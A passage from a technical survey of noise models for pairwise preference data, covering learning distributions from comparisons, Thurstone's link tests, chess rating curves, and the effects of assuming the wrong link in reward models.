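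The proof of the guaranteed gain depends on the slope of the link, which differs between noise families. The largest gap among m answers grows like √(log m), and the proof divides the sampling error, which shrinks roughly like 1/√m, by the slope at that gap. For logistic and Laplace noise, the slope falls more slowly than any power of m, so the error still vanishes. For Gaussian noise, the slope falls like a power of m, and the same argument works only if the spread is more than four times σ_r. A different proof might remove this condition, since the best answers are also compared with many answers of similar quality, where the Gaussian link is steep.

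## Learning a Gaussian or Laplace distribution from samples and comparisons

The Gaussian and Laplace distributions have so far described the judge's errors, but they can also describe the items being compared. Suppose each item is a number drawn from a Gaussian or Laplace distribution with an unknown centre, and the judge prefers whichever of two items is more typical of that distribution. An analyst could estimate the centre from the items alone, for example by averaging them, but the judge's choices may improve the estimate.

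Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, calculate how much. In their model, both items in a pair come independently from the same distribution. The analyst knows its width, which is the covariance Σ for a Gaussian or the scale b for a Laplace distribution, but not its centre θ. An item's latent reward is its log-probability, meaning the logarithm of the distribution's density at that item. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the reward gap between items x and y is

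Δ = (x − y)(θ − (x + y)/2),

and for a Laplace distribution it is

Δ = (|y − θ| − |x − θ|)/b.

Both gaps are positive exactly when x is closer to θ than y is, so a judge who makes no errors always prefers the item nearer the centre.

Log-probability rewards resemble those in DPO, which also come from a model's own probabilities. Jourdan and colleagues connect their model to training in rounds, where judges compare answers from the latest version of a language model. If such training converges, the same distribution eventually both produces the answers and determines the preferences. Jourdan and colleagues do not claim that their method would work for training real language models.

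### Midpoints around the centre

Suppose the true centre is 0. The first pair is −0.5 and 1.3, and the judge prefers −0.5. The midpoint of the pair is 0.4, and every number below 0.4 is closer to −0.5 than to 1.3, so the centre must be below 0.4. The second pair is −1.1 and 0.7, with a midpoint of −0.2. The judge prefers 0.7, so the centre must be above −0.2. After two labels, the centre is known to lie between −0.2 and 0.4. A third pair with a midpoint of 1 would not narrow this interval.

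After n labels, the feasible interval runs between the nearest midpoints on either side of the centre. For a Gaussian with variance 1, the midpoint of a pair has variance ½ and density 1/√π ≈ 0.564 at the centre. There are therefore about 0.564n midpoints per unit of length near the centre, and the nearest one on each side is on average √π/n ≈ 1.77/n away.

Doubling the number of pairs halves the length of this interval. The average of the 2n items has a standard error of 1/√(2n), so halving that error takes four times as many pairs. Jourdan and colleagues cite a textbook problem that has the faster rate without any judge. If items are drawn uniformly between θ and θ + 1, the smallest item overestimates θ by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

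The same calculation applies to midpoints of Laplace items. When two independent Laplace variables both have a mean of zero, their sum has the same distribution as their difference. The sum's density at zero is therefore 1/(4b), the slope of the independent-Laplace link at a gap of zero. Halving the sum to get the midpoint doubles this density to 1/(2b), so the nearest midpoint on each side is 2b/n away on average. With a standard deviation of 1, this distance is 1.41/n, which is 20% less than for the Gaussian.

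### The general proof and its constants

For each pair and each direction, let V be the distance a candidate centre can move from the true one before it contradicts the judge's label. The smallest V among the n pairs limits how far the feasible region extends in that direction.

Let G(ε) be the probability that a pair has a V between 0 and ε. The chance that no pair rules out a candidate at distance ε is then

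(1 − G(ε))ⁿ ≤ exp(−nG(ε)).

For small ε, G(ε) is close to ε/A, where 1/A is the density of V at zero. Setting the bound equal to a small probability δ gives ε = A·log(1/δ)/n, which is the 1/n rate.

The constant A is √π for a standard one-dimensional Gaussian and 2b for a Laplace distribution, the same average distances as before. Covering both sides of the centre changes log(1/δ) to log(2/δ). For Gaussian items, with 95% probability, every point in the feasible interval is therefore within about 6.5/n of the true centre, plus a term of order 1/n². With n = 1,000 pairs, the main term is about 0.0065.

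The proof requires that no other centre gives the same labels, that some pairs can rule out candidates in every direction, and that V has a positive density at zero. It also replaces the reward gap with a linear approximation around the true centre. The approximation is exact for Gaussian items, whose gap is already linear in θ. For Laplace items, Jourdan and colleagues check that whenever the approximation rules out a candidate, the real label does too.

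In d dimensions, a label places the centre on one side of the plane halfway between the two items (after rescaling the axes so that Σ is the identity matrix). This plane may be a poor guide to any particular direction. In 20 dimensions, the line joining two items is usually almost perpendicular to a given direction, so a candidate can move a long way in that direction before crossing the plane. For Gaussian items,

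A = π Γ((d + 1)/2)/Γ(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A rises from 1.77 in one dimension to 9.8 in 20, and grows like 2.2√d. (The formula in the paper's main text has the gamma ratio upside down, but the appendix has it right.)

The upper bound on the error must hold in all directions at once, which adds another factor of d. The error is then of order d^(3/2)/n, ignoring logarithms, once n is much larger than d². With samples alone, the error is of order √(d/n).

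No method can improve on the 1/n rate. Suppose the centre of a standard Gaussian is either 0 or 0.0001, and the analyst has 1,000 labelled pairs. The two candidates give different labels only for a pair whose midpoint falls between them. The expected number of such pairs is 0.056, so about 95% of datasets contain none. The items' values add little information, since their average has a standard error of 0.022.

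Jourdan and colleagues turn this reasoning into a lower bound using the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. When two centres are ε apart, the squared distance between the distributions of the items is of order ε², but the labels add a term of order ε. The more familiar KL divergence doesn't work here because it becomes infinite when one candidate distribution gives zero probability to a label that is possible under the other. For d-dimensional Gaussians the lower bound is of order d/n, which leaves an unexplained factor of √d between the two bounds.

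### Simulations with up to 10,000 pairs

To test the theory, Jourdan and colleagues simulated up to n = 10,000 pairs from Gaussian distributions in 1 and 20 dimensions. In one dimension, errors averaged over 1,000 runs shrank like 1/n for the methods that treated labels as strict constraints and like 1/√n for the others.

Estimation was harder in twenty dimensions. With few pairs, an arbitrary point in the feasible region was a poor estimate, probably because the region still extended far in some directions. The best method in these simulations picked the feasible point with the highest likelihood, which for Gaussian items is the one nearest the sample average. For any number of pairs, this nearest point is at least as close to the true centre as the average is, because the feasible region is convex and contains the true centre. Moving to the nearest point of a convex region never increases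 the distance to any point inside it.

In one dimension, the midpoint of the feasible interval did better still. For large n, the sample average nearly always lies outside the interval, so the nearest feasible point is an endpoint, which is on average 1.77/n from the truth. The midpoint's average error is half that, 0.89/n.

The errors for Laplace items also shrank like 1/n, although that experiment had only 10 runs.

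### When the judge makes errors

With a noisy judge, the rate returns to 1/√n. The most useful pairs have midpoints very close to the centre, so their two items are almost equally good. For example, suppose two Gaussian items are 2 apart and their midpoint is 0.01 from the centre. The reward gap is 0.02, so a judge who follows the logistic link prefers the better item only 50.5% of the time.

Noisy labels still add some Fisher information about the centre. For logistic noise, the average amount per pair is

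E[p(1 − p)(dΔ/dθ)²],

where p is the preference probability and E denotes the average over pairs. For standard Gaussian items, Jourdan and colleagues estimate this at about 0.34. The two items contribute 2 by themselves, so a label adds 17%. That is worth as much as 17% more unlabelled pairs, and it reduces the standard error by about 8%. The gain gets smaller as the number of dimensions increases.

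With Laplace items, only pairs on opposite sides of the centre add information. If both items are on the same side, a small shift in θ changes both distances by the same amount and leaves the reward gap unchanged. Half of all pairs lie on opposite sides, and for these dΔ/dθ is 2/b or −2/b. The items' distances from the centre are independent exponential variables with mean b, so the size of the gap is exponential with mean 1. Substituting w = exp(−|Δ|) gives the average of p(1 − p) over these pairs:

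∫₀¹ w/(1 + w)² dw = ln 2 − ½ = 0.193.

Multiplying by ½ and by 4/b² gives 0.386/b² per label. The two items contribute 2/b², so the gain is 19%.

For Laplace items, the paper gives the added information as 0.16 × 4/b², which would mean a gain of 32% rather than the 19% above. But the appendix does not derive the constant 0.16, and its formula for dΔ/dθ leads to ½(ln 2 − ½) ≈ 0.097 instead, which agrees with the 19%.

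Jourdan and colleagues analyse only logistic noise. If the judge's noise difference has the same spread but a different shape, a label on Laplace items adds about 16% to the information in the two items under the Gaussian link and 27% under the Laplace link. The amount of noise matters much more than its shape. If the logistic noise were ten times smaller, a label would add over four times as much information as the two items contain, though the error would still shrink like 1/√n.

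The table gives the average error in the estimated centre, calculated from large-sample formulas, for one-dimensional items with a standard deviation of 1. The last row uses the middle of the feasible interval as the estimate.

| Labels | Gaussian, 100 pairs | Gaussian, 10,000 pairs | Laplace, 100 pairs | Laplace, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 0.0056 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| Logistic noise | 0.052 | 0.0052 | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
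| No errors | 0.0089 | 0.000089 | 0.0071 | 0.000071 |

Even with error-free labels, fitting with the usual logistic loss does not achieve the fast rate. The estimate converges to the true centre, but its error shrinks only like 1/√n, because a centre that contradicts some labels can have a lower loss if it fits others better. Five other common losses, including the hinge and squared losses, performed about as well as the logistic loss in a small simulation.

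Jourdan and colleagues did not find the gain from noisy labels in their experiments, where adding the labels gave larger errors than using the items alone. They interpret this as a weakness of large-sample theory. This explanation is surprising in one dimension, where thousands of pairs should be enough for the theory to be accurate.

Log-probability rewards can also be used to learn an expert's beliefs from their judgements of which of two values is more plausible. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024) does this with exponential noise on each option, which gives the Laplace link for pairs. If the noise has a mean of 1, the probability that the expert picks the less plausible value is half the ratio of the lower density to the higher. For example, an expert picks a value that is half as plausible as the alternative 25% of the time. With infinitely many options, the expert's choice becomes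 a random draw from the believed distribution.

### Comparisons that teach nothing

Error-free comparisons reveal a parameter only if changing it would reverse some preferences. The density of an exponential distribution falls as numbers increase from zero, so the judge always prefers the smaller of two numbers, whatever the rate. Similarly, if a Laplace distribution has a known centre and an unknown scale, the judge prefers the item nearer the centre at every scale. If items are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, they are all equally probable and the judge has no preference.

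Noise can make comparisons informative in some of these cases. A larger Laplace scale b brings the rewards closer together, so the item with the lower reward is preferred more often. With logistic noise, a label adds about 8% to the information that the two items contain about b, while an error-free label adds nothing. The same noise slows learning about the centre.

This works only if the analyst knows how noisy the judge is, because labels determine reward gaps only relative to the noise. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which also uses log-density rewards, includes the noise level explicitly in its models because knowing that level is crucial for identifying the density.

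Comparing each item's probability with its probability under a reference model, as DPO does, also removes information. Let both distributions be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the reference have centre θ₀. The reward gap becomes

Δ = (x − y)(θ − θ₀).

If θ is above θ₀, an error-free judge always prefers the larger number. The labels show which side of θ₀ θ is on, but not how far away it is. In several dimensions, error-free labels can reveal the direction from θ₀ to θ but not the distance. Noisy labels would also reveal the distance.

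Using any increasing function of the density as the reward gives the same error-free labels. For Gaussian items, the 1/n rate also holds if the judge requires a fixed margin.

The fast rate depends on the items being continuous. For a biased coin, one comparison of heads with tails shows which side is more likely, and further error-free comparisons add nothing. Jourdan and colleagues leave open how much comparisons help with discrete distributions. Text is discrete, but the number of possible answers is enormous, so it is unclear how much of this analysis applies to language models.

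### Good and bad labels for single items

A judge can also rate items one at a time. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, study a judge who calls an item good if its density exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise. If the distribution is a Gaussian with unit variance and the threshold makes half the items good, an item is good when it lies within 0.674 of the centre. A good label on 0.5 therefore puts the centre between −0.174 and 1.174. A bad label on 0.7 rules out centres from 0.026 to 1.374, leaving those between −0.174 and 0.026.

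The feasible interval again shrinks like 1/n. In this example, its ends are on average 1.57/n from the centre after n labels, compared with 1.77/n after n pairwise labels. The two kinds of label are therefore about equally informative here, although each comparison requires two items.

Good labels alone give the 1/n rate for Gaussian and Laplace items. They also make computation easier in several dimensions, because each one confines the centre to a convex region, whereas a bad label leaves a non-convex set of candidates with a hole in it.

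An analyst who doesn't know the threshold still knows that every good item has a higher density than every bad one. Pairing each of fifty good items with each of fifty bad ones gives 2,500 comparisons that do not depend on the threshold. These comparisons are not independent because they share items, but Jourdan and Flammarion proved that the 1/n rate still holds for Gaussian and Laplace items.

Neither type of feedback is always more informative. For exponential items, comparisons give no information about the rate, but good and bad labels locate the point where the density crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this point is 0.693 whether the rate is 1 or 2, so the labels cannot distinguish these two rates, but the average size of the items can.

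The density of a standard Gaussian never exceeds 0.399, so with the same threshold of 0.5 the judge calls every item bad and the labels are useless. Comparisons still work because the threshold cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Jourdan and Flammarion also construct a distribution in which positive items are always good and negative items are always bad, whatever the parameter. Both labels occur, but they add no information beyond the items themselves, while comparisons still give the 1/n rate.

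In these simulations, errors again shrink like 1/n for methods that use the labels as strict constraints. Adding noisy logistic labels gives slightly smaller errors than using the items alone, as the theory predicts.

Strict constraints fail if even a small share of labels is wrong. With a random error rate of 1%, the chance that the true centre is consistent with all of 1,000 labels is about 1 in 23,000. Jourdan and Flammarion argue, but have not proved, that such errors need not bring back the 1/√n rate. The probability of a good label still jumps from 1% to 99% at the boundary, and a method that tolerates some contradictions might locate this jump with an error of order 1/n. With the Gaussian, Laplace and logistic links, the preference probability instead passes smoothly through 50% as the reward gap changes sign.

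## Testing which noise family fits the data

For a single item, the Gaussian shape of the noise can be treated as a definition. Thurstone argued in 1927 that a psychological scale is an artificial construct, so we may space it in whatever way makes the judge's impressions of an item normally distributed. No data on that item alone could contradict this, because stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others can make any continuous distribution normal.

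But the same stretch has to work for every other item, so the definition can be tested. Thurstone held that only one form of distribution could give consistent results across items. He thought a rectangular distribution would leave gross discrepancies, and he wanted someone to check whether the Gaussian left smaller residuals than triangular and other shapes. He had no proof that it did, and kept the Gaussian because it agreed closely with the existing data.

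Thurstone's claim is correct if the noise is the same for every item. Suppose the impressions of an item with reward r have the cumulative distribution G(x − r), and a stretch h of the scale gives them the distribution H(h(x) − s(r)), where s(r) is the item's new reward. Writing k for the function H⁻¹(G), we get

k(x − r) = h(x) − s(r).

If r rises by some amount, the right side falls by an amount that does not depend on x. So k changes by the same amount over all intervals of equal length. Its graph is therefore a straight line, and H is only a rescaled copy of G.

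The claim fails if the noise is allowed to grow with the reward. Taking the exponential of every impression turns Gaussian noise with equal variances into skewed, log-normal noise that is larger for better items. The exponential preserves the order of any two impressions, so every label stays the same, and no amount of choice data could distinguish the two descriptions.

### Predicting a third preference rate

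Two answers give only one preference rate, and every link can reproduce it exactly with some gap between their scores. The links in this comparison are therefore what Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, calls formally equivalent, or empirically indistinguishable, for a single pair. Three answers give three pairwise rates but only two independent gaps, so two rates determine the gaps and the third tests whether the link fits.

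Testing the link function requires comparisons that form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. If a judge compares every answer only with the same reference, each preference rate determines its own reward gap, so every link function fits perfectly. Comparing with a single reference is still among the best designs for estimating rewards.

Suppose the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. By the combination rules, the judge should prefer A to C with probability 0.954 under the Gaussian link and 0.920 under the Laplace, with the other two links in between. With n labels per pair and the Laplace link, the observed rate for A over C has a variance of 0.92 × 0.08/n, or 0.074/n. The prediction comes from two observed rates, so its sampling error adds 0.051/n to the variance. The difference between 0.954 and 0.920 equals two standard errors when n is about 440.

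Even then, if the noise is really Gaussian, the test rejects the Laplace link only about half the time. Doubling the number of labels raises this to about four times in five. Other comparisons need more labels. By the same two-standard-error criterion, separating the Gaussian link from the logistic takes about 2,300 labels per pair, and separating the logistic from the independent-Laplace takes about 8,900.

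The number of labels needed to separate the Gaussian from the Laplace link depends on which answers are compared. Two steps of 85% need about 390 labels per pair, while two steps of 60% need about 11,000. Very strong preferences also need more labels, with nearly 1,200 per pair for two steps of 95%.

In the earlier example with a hundred labels per pair, the first two rates were 73% and 80%. From these, the Gaussian link predicts a third rate of 92.7%, and the Laplace link predicts 89.2%. The observed rate of 92% is within one standard error of both predictions.

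All of this assumes that every pair has the same spread. A Gaussian model with an unrestricted covariance matrix can fit two 80% rates alongside any third rate of 80% or more, which includes the predictions of all four links. A third rate of 92% could therefore come from Laplace noise with equal spreads or from Gaussian noise with unequal ones. If the Gaussian noise is independent but each answer has its own variance, the analyst needs at least five answers to test the model, because five answers give ten rates for eight unknowns.

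### Tilted lines and bent lines

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later proposed a check for unequal variances that uses many items at once. It compares each of two items, 1 and 2, with every other item k. Let x₁ₖ be Φ⁻¹ of the share of judges who prefer item 1 to k, and define x₂ₖ likewise. If all the variances are equal, x₁ₖ − x₂ₖ is the same for every k, so plotting x₁ₖ against x₂ₖ gives a straight line with a slope of one. If item 1 is noisier than item 2, x₁ₖ varies less and the line is flatter. Thurstone advised using Case V, which assumes equal variances, when the slopes are close to one, and Case III otherwise.

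He tried this on 250 Chicago high-school pupils, who chose which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of thirteen groups. The lines did not have a slope of one. The average discrepancy between observed and fitted preference rates was 3.6 percentage points under Case V and 2.5 under Case III. Case III has twelve more free parameters, so it was bound to fit somewhat better. But with 250 pupils, sampling error alone produces an average discrepancy of about 2.5 points on an evenly split pair and 1.5 on a 90–10 pair. Case III therefore fits nearly as well as one could expect, while Case V probably does not.

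The same plot can also reveal a wrong link, which bends the line instead of tilting it. Suppose items 1 and 2 are half a spread apart and the noise difference is Laplace. Then x₁ₖ − x₂ₖ is 0.76 when item k lies midway between them, but 0.29 when k lies two spreads below the worse one. With Gaussian noise, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

Thurstone had already checked the Gaussian model's residuals in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, using Case V to fit the choices of 239 undergraduates among 21 groups. The fitted and observed preference rates differed by an average of 3.0 points over 210 pairs. For comparison, when the same students met the same pair twice on one form, the preference rates differed by an average of 1.9 points. Thurstone called the fit surprisingly accurate, considering how mixed the group of students was.

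The result supports the general approach more than it supports Gaussian noise. Thurstone did not fit another distribution. A logistic curve can stay within 1 percentage point of a Gaussian one everywhere, so an average discrepancy of 3 points cannot rule out logistic noise. He also excluded rates above 97% or below 3% from the scaling because they were too unreliable, and the noise families differ most in relative terms at those rates.

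### Held-out labels and large gaps

With many items and uneven numbers of labels, it's easier to compare links by how well they predict labels held out of the fit. Each link gets its own fitted scale, and the link with the lowest average loss, −log F(Δ), on the held-out labels predicts best.

Gaussian and logistic curves are hard to tell apart because they can be scaled to stay within 1 percentage point of each other. Even if the rewards are known, it takes about 36,000 held-out labels for the difference in loss to reach two standard errors when the reward gap is 0.57 standard deviations of the Gaussian, where the better answer wins about 72% of the time. At a gap of 2 standard deviations, it takes about 5,000. The curves are about 1 point apart at both gaps, but upsets are rare at the larger one, so the same point is a larger relative difference: the Gaussian predicts an upset rate of 2.3%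 and the logistic 3.2%.

To look at large gaps separately, the analyst groups held-out pairs by predicted gap and compares the predicted upset rate in each group with the observed one. More upsets than predicted at the largest gaps would suggest a heavier tail than the model assumes.

Errors in the estimated rewards have the same effect. In chess, the standard rating formula gives a player an expected score of 76.0% against an opponent rated 200 points lower. If the opponent's true strength is equally likely to be 100 points above or below that rating, the expected score is the average of 64.0% and 84.9%, which is 74.5%. The favourite does worse than predicted even though the formula is exactly right for true strengths. Selecting the pairs with the largest estimated gaps makes this worse, because those gaps tend to be overestimates.

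Another way to look for misfit is to learn the curve from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* starts from the logistic link, then alternates between updating the curve and updating the rewards. In simulations with a Cauchy link, whose tails are even heavier than the Laplace's, the learned curve often predicted unseen pairs better than the logistic. When data was plentiful, the likely cause was that the logistic link was wrong. But the learned curve also did better when data was scarce, and the paper attributes this to overfitting by the logistic model. Better prediction alone is therefore not evidence of a different noise family.

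The paper found a similar pattern in sport. In one season each of English football and American baseball, the learned curve helped only when the training share was small. In professional tennis, with 457 players, it helped over a wider range of training shares, and the paper cautiously suggests that the logistic link may be wrong there. Too many rounds of updating made predictions worse, so the paper recommends choosing the number of rounds by cross-validation. A learned curve can also assign zero probability to an outcome that then happens, which makes the held-out log loss infinite. The paper's main comparisons use squared error, which avoids this problem but gives rare upsets less weight.

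### A formal test

Makur and Singh developed a test for one link function F at a time. The null hypothesis is that some set of rewards reproduces every preference probability through F. The alternative is that even the best-fitting rewards leave a root-mean-square discrepancy of at least ε.

The test splits the labels on each pair in half and fits the rewards to one half by maximum likelihood, which gives a predicted rate F̂ for each pair. If the other half has m labels and Z of them favour the first item, the pair contributes

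Z(Z − 1)/(m(m − 1)) + F̂² − 2F̂Z/m

to the test statistic T. The average value of this expression is (p − F̂)², where p is the true preference rate. The first term estimates p² by multiplying different labels together, because squaring the observed share Z/m would give too large a value on average.

For example, suppose 46 of 50 labels favour A and the fitted rate is 0.892. The squared difference between 0.92 and 0.892 is 0.0008, but the pair contributes −0.0007 to T because sampling error alone would typically produce a larger difference. A large positive T means the discrepancies across all pairs are too big to be sampling error.

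If judges compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest discrepancy that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). A test is reliable if its worst-case probabilities of falsely rejecting the model and of missing a misfit add up to at most one half. Adding items helps because each one brings many new preference rates but only one new reward.

The theory does not give a usable constant, so Makur and Singh obtain the threshold by simulation. They draw random rewards, generate labels from the link, compute T, and take the 95th percentile over 400 repetitions. With 15 to 55 items, the threshold was about 0.75n/k when every pair was compared and 0.4n/k when the comparisons formed a grid. It was almost the same for the Gaussian and logistic links, and hardly changed when the rewards formed two clusters. The false rejection rate stayed close to the intended 5%. A version that used all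 the labels for both steps made fewer errors overall, although the proofs depend on splitting the labels between the steps.

The proofs also require independent labels, preference rates bounded away from 0 and 1, and a strongly log-concave link over the range of possible gaps. Of the four links, only the Laplace fails the last condition, a problem Makur and Singh don't discuss. An analyst can still compute T for the Laplace link and simulate a threshold, but the guarantees don't apply and the best-fitting rewards may not be unique.

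Few studies compare links on language-model preferences. In one of them, Makur and Singh tested the Gaussian and logistic links on Chatbot Arena votes, starting with the five chatbots that appeared most often and extending the set to 21. They repeated the test with different random splits. T exceeded the threshold in about 10% of splits with few chatbots and in about 60% with 21. They consider groups of about nine to fit well.

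Both links failed in much the same way, so the noise family is probably not the main cause. The test counts votes separately by which chatbot's answer came first, while both models ignore the order. With 21 chatbots and 200 votes for each order, an advantage of 2 percentage points for the first answer would on average push T over the threshold. Differences between prompts and voters could do the same.

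The test also had little power to separate the Gaussian and logistic links. At that size, the threshold corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 1.3 points, and the two curves can match each other to within 1 point. The Laplace link differs more from both, but Makur and Singh did not test it on these votes.

They also applied the test to professional basketball. Results from a few seasons were consistent with both links, but rejections became more frequent over longer periods. One would expect this under any noise family if teams change over the years.

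### One family from Laplace to Gaussian

Hamilton and colleagues cite Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) and a 1967 paper by Chambers and Cox for the view that fitted logistic and Gaussian models are usually very similar. The models are not equivalent, since their predictions for a third pair differ, but their similar fits explain why ordinary datasets rarely show which one fits better.

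*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) connects the Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models through a contest in which two players score points at random and the first to reach r points wins. The waiting time for r points has a gamma distribution, and a player's reward is the logarithm of their scoring rate. When r = 1, the waiting times are exponential, which gives Bradley-Terry. As r grows, the link function approaches the Gaussian one.

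The gamma distribution is also defined for r below 1, and the family approaches the Laplace link as r approaches 0. When r is very small, a standard gamma variable X falls below x with probability close to xʳ, for x below 1. This makes −r·log X nearly exponential with mean 1, and the difference of two such independent variables is nearly Laplace. The table shows the predicted probability of preferring A to C for each r, when A is preferred to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time.

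| Shape r | Link | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Laplace | 0.920 |
| 0.5 | | 0.933 |
| 1 | Logistic | 0.941 |
| 2 | | 0.947 |
| Very large | Gaussian | 0.954 |

An analyst can therefore estimate r together with the rewards and report a range of plausible values, which is more informative than choosing the best-fitting of three links. The independent-Laplace link is outside the family, but its prediction of 0.934 is close to the prediction for r = 0.5.

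### What chess results show

Chess provides far more data than most preference studies. Arpad Elo's original rating system gave each player's performance a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. If both players are equally variable, the difference between their performances has a standard deviation of 200√2, or about 283 points, according to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024).

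The US Chess Federation later replaced the normal curve with a logistic one. It found that the normal curve did not represent results accurately, particularly for lower-rated players, and that the logistic fit better. The logistic formula is also easier to work with. The two curves agree almost exactly at a rating difference of 200 points, but at 600 points the weaker player's expected score is 1.7% under the normal curve and 3.1% under the logistic.

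FIDE, the international chess federation, appears to have kept Elo's older normal curve for at least some purposes. Its table for performance ratings converts a 99% score into a difference of 677 points, which is closer to the 658 given by the normal curve than to the 798 given by the logistic.

The logistic curve can fit better than the normal curve and still be wrong. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared the logistic formula with about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2,000. Playing White was worth about 35 rating points on average. Lower-rated players did better than the formula predicted, and when White was rated 417 points above Black, this effect cancelled the whole advantage of playing White.

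This result alone suggests a heavier tail than the logistic. But in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, Berg found that the higher-rated program did better than predicted. In Berg's model, a program rated 3,400 that plays White against one rated 3,200 performs as if it were rated 119 points higher. White's usual advantage would explain about 39 of those points. A lighter tail can't explain the rest, since the normal and logistic curves both predict a score of 76.0% at a difference of 200 points. Either the programs' ratings must be too close together, or something else must differ between the two sets of games.

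Draws are one possible explanation for the error. The formula predicts an average score, with a draw counted as half a win, rather than the probability of winning. Equally rated programs in Berg's data drew between 46% and 84% of their games, compared with 35% to 55% for people. Berg also used a linear regression on the rating difference, which shows the direction of the error but not the shape of the curve.

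The gap between predicted and actual results in human chess games has also changed over time. Lichess' *Ratings Are Broken* reports an analysis by the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found that in 2012 lower-rated players already won more often than predicted, and that the excess has grown since. A fixed noise family would not produce this trend, but ratings that lag behind players' true strength could, for instance if many lower-rated players are improving quickly.

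### Datasets with one label per pair

Most language-model preference datasets have none of the structure these tests need. If each prompt has two answers and one label, there is no preference rate to compare with a prediction and no third answer to complete a loop of comparisons.

If no answer appears in more than one pair, every link function can fit any set of preference rates perfectly, so more labels on the same pairs would not help distinguish the noise families.

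A neural reward model restores some constraints because it scores every text with the same parameters. A difference in held-out loss then depends on the link, the rewards the network can represent, and how training went. If the Gaussian link does worse, the noise may have heavier tails than a Gaussian, or the shared learning rate may suit the logistic loss better.

Such data contain almost no information about the tails. If 1% of 100,000 pairs have a true gap of 4 spreads, all four links predict fewer than two upsets among those 1,000 comparisons. Annotators who click the wrong answer 1% of the time would add about 10 more. The analyst also doesn't know which 1,000 pairs these are, because the gaps are estimated from the labels.

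A small dedicated experiment would be more informative than a large dataset of this kind. Collecting 440 labels on each pair of three answers to one prompt would take 1,320 labels. A language model could supply them in separate conversations, but the result would describe that model's noise on that prompt, and human annotators might have a different noise family.

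## What happens when the wrong noise family is assumed

Analysts cannot identify the noise family from most preference datasets, so they have to assume one and may get it wrong. Suppose the difference between a judge's noise on two answers follows a Laplace distribution, but the analyst fits a Gaussian link. Answers A, B and C are evenly spaced, and judges compare each pair equally often. The table shows the best Gaussian fit with unlimited labels, with gaps measured in spreads.

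| Pair | True rate | Fitted rate | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.648 | 0.767 |
| B over C | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.648 | 0.767 |
| A over C | 0.920 | 0.937 | 1.296 | 1.534 |

The Gaussian fit ranks the answers correctly but makes every gap 18% too wide. A gap of 0.842 would reproduce the 80% win rates for A over B and B over C, but two such gaps would make A beat C 95.4% of the time. The fitted gaps are therefore narrower than 0.842, and they predict too few wins for A over B and B over C and too many for A over C. More labels would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this error.

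The compromise also depends on which pairs the judges compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the Bradley-Terry loss measures the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preference rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The same holds for any link, because every loss has the form −log F. In the example, the fitted gap between neighbours would be 0.70 if almost all the labels compared A with C, and 0.84 if almost none did. With the right link, one set of rewards brings every divergence to zero, so the mix of pairs no longer affects the fitted rewards.

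An error of 18% in every gap is harmless if it only changes the unit, but when the items are unevenly spaced, the Gaussian fit also distorts the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose the true Laplace rates are 60% for A over B, 95% for B over C and 96% for A over C. The gap between B and C is then 10.3 times the gap between A and B, but the Gaussian fit makes it only 6.8 times as large. The fitted rates are 59.2%, 94.4% and 96.6%, all within a percentage point of the true rates, so a good fit to the rates is weak evidence that the relative gaps are right.

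Reward models that compute rewards from features can sometimes avoid this distortion. Li and Duan proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* that, under suitable conditions, maximum likelihood with the wrong link can still recover the feature weights up to a common factor. Duan and Li (1991) state the main condition for least squares in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*. Applied to preferences, it requires that among pairs with the same reward gap, the average difference in each feature be a linear function of that gap. Feature differences with a joint Gaussian distribution satisfy this condition. The uneven example violates it if A and B differ only in tone and B and C only in accuracy, because the small gap then comes from tone and the larger one from accuracy.

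Pukdee and colleagues also describe data for which the logistic link is right by construction. Suppose a developer takes every preferred answer from a strong language model and every rejected answer from a weak one, independently. Let p₊(y) and p₋(y) be the probabilities that the strong and weak models write answer y. Among the pairs that contain both A and B, the share with A as the preferred answer is

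p₊(A)p₋(B) / [p₊(A)p₋(B) + p₊(B)p₋(A)].

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward log(p₊/p₋). No judge is involved, so there is no judging noise, and a Gaussian link would be wrong however human judges behave. The reward measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, which may or may not correlate with quality.

### When the order survives

If the true rates follow one increasing link and judges compare all pairs equally often, then fitting any other symmetric, increasing link still gives the right order, given enough labels. To see why, suppose A is better than B but the fit gives B the higher reward. Now exchange their two fitted rewards. For a third answer K, let p_AK and p_BK be the true rates at which A and B beat it. The exchange changes the average log-likelihood of comparisons with K by

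(p_AK − p_BK) · [ℓ(r_B − r_K) − ℓ(r_A − r_K)],

where the r's are the fitted rewards before the exchange and ℓ(x) = log(F(x)/F(−x)). Both factors are positive, because A beats K more often than B does and ℓ increases with x. The direct comparison between A and B gains too, since A wins most of the time. The exchange therefore improves the fit, so the original fit cannot have been the best one.

The argument holds if A and B are compared with the same opponents equally often. If the link is log-concave, as all four links here are, the argument also holds when the two answers in each pair are independent samples from the same language model.

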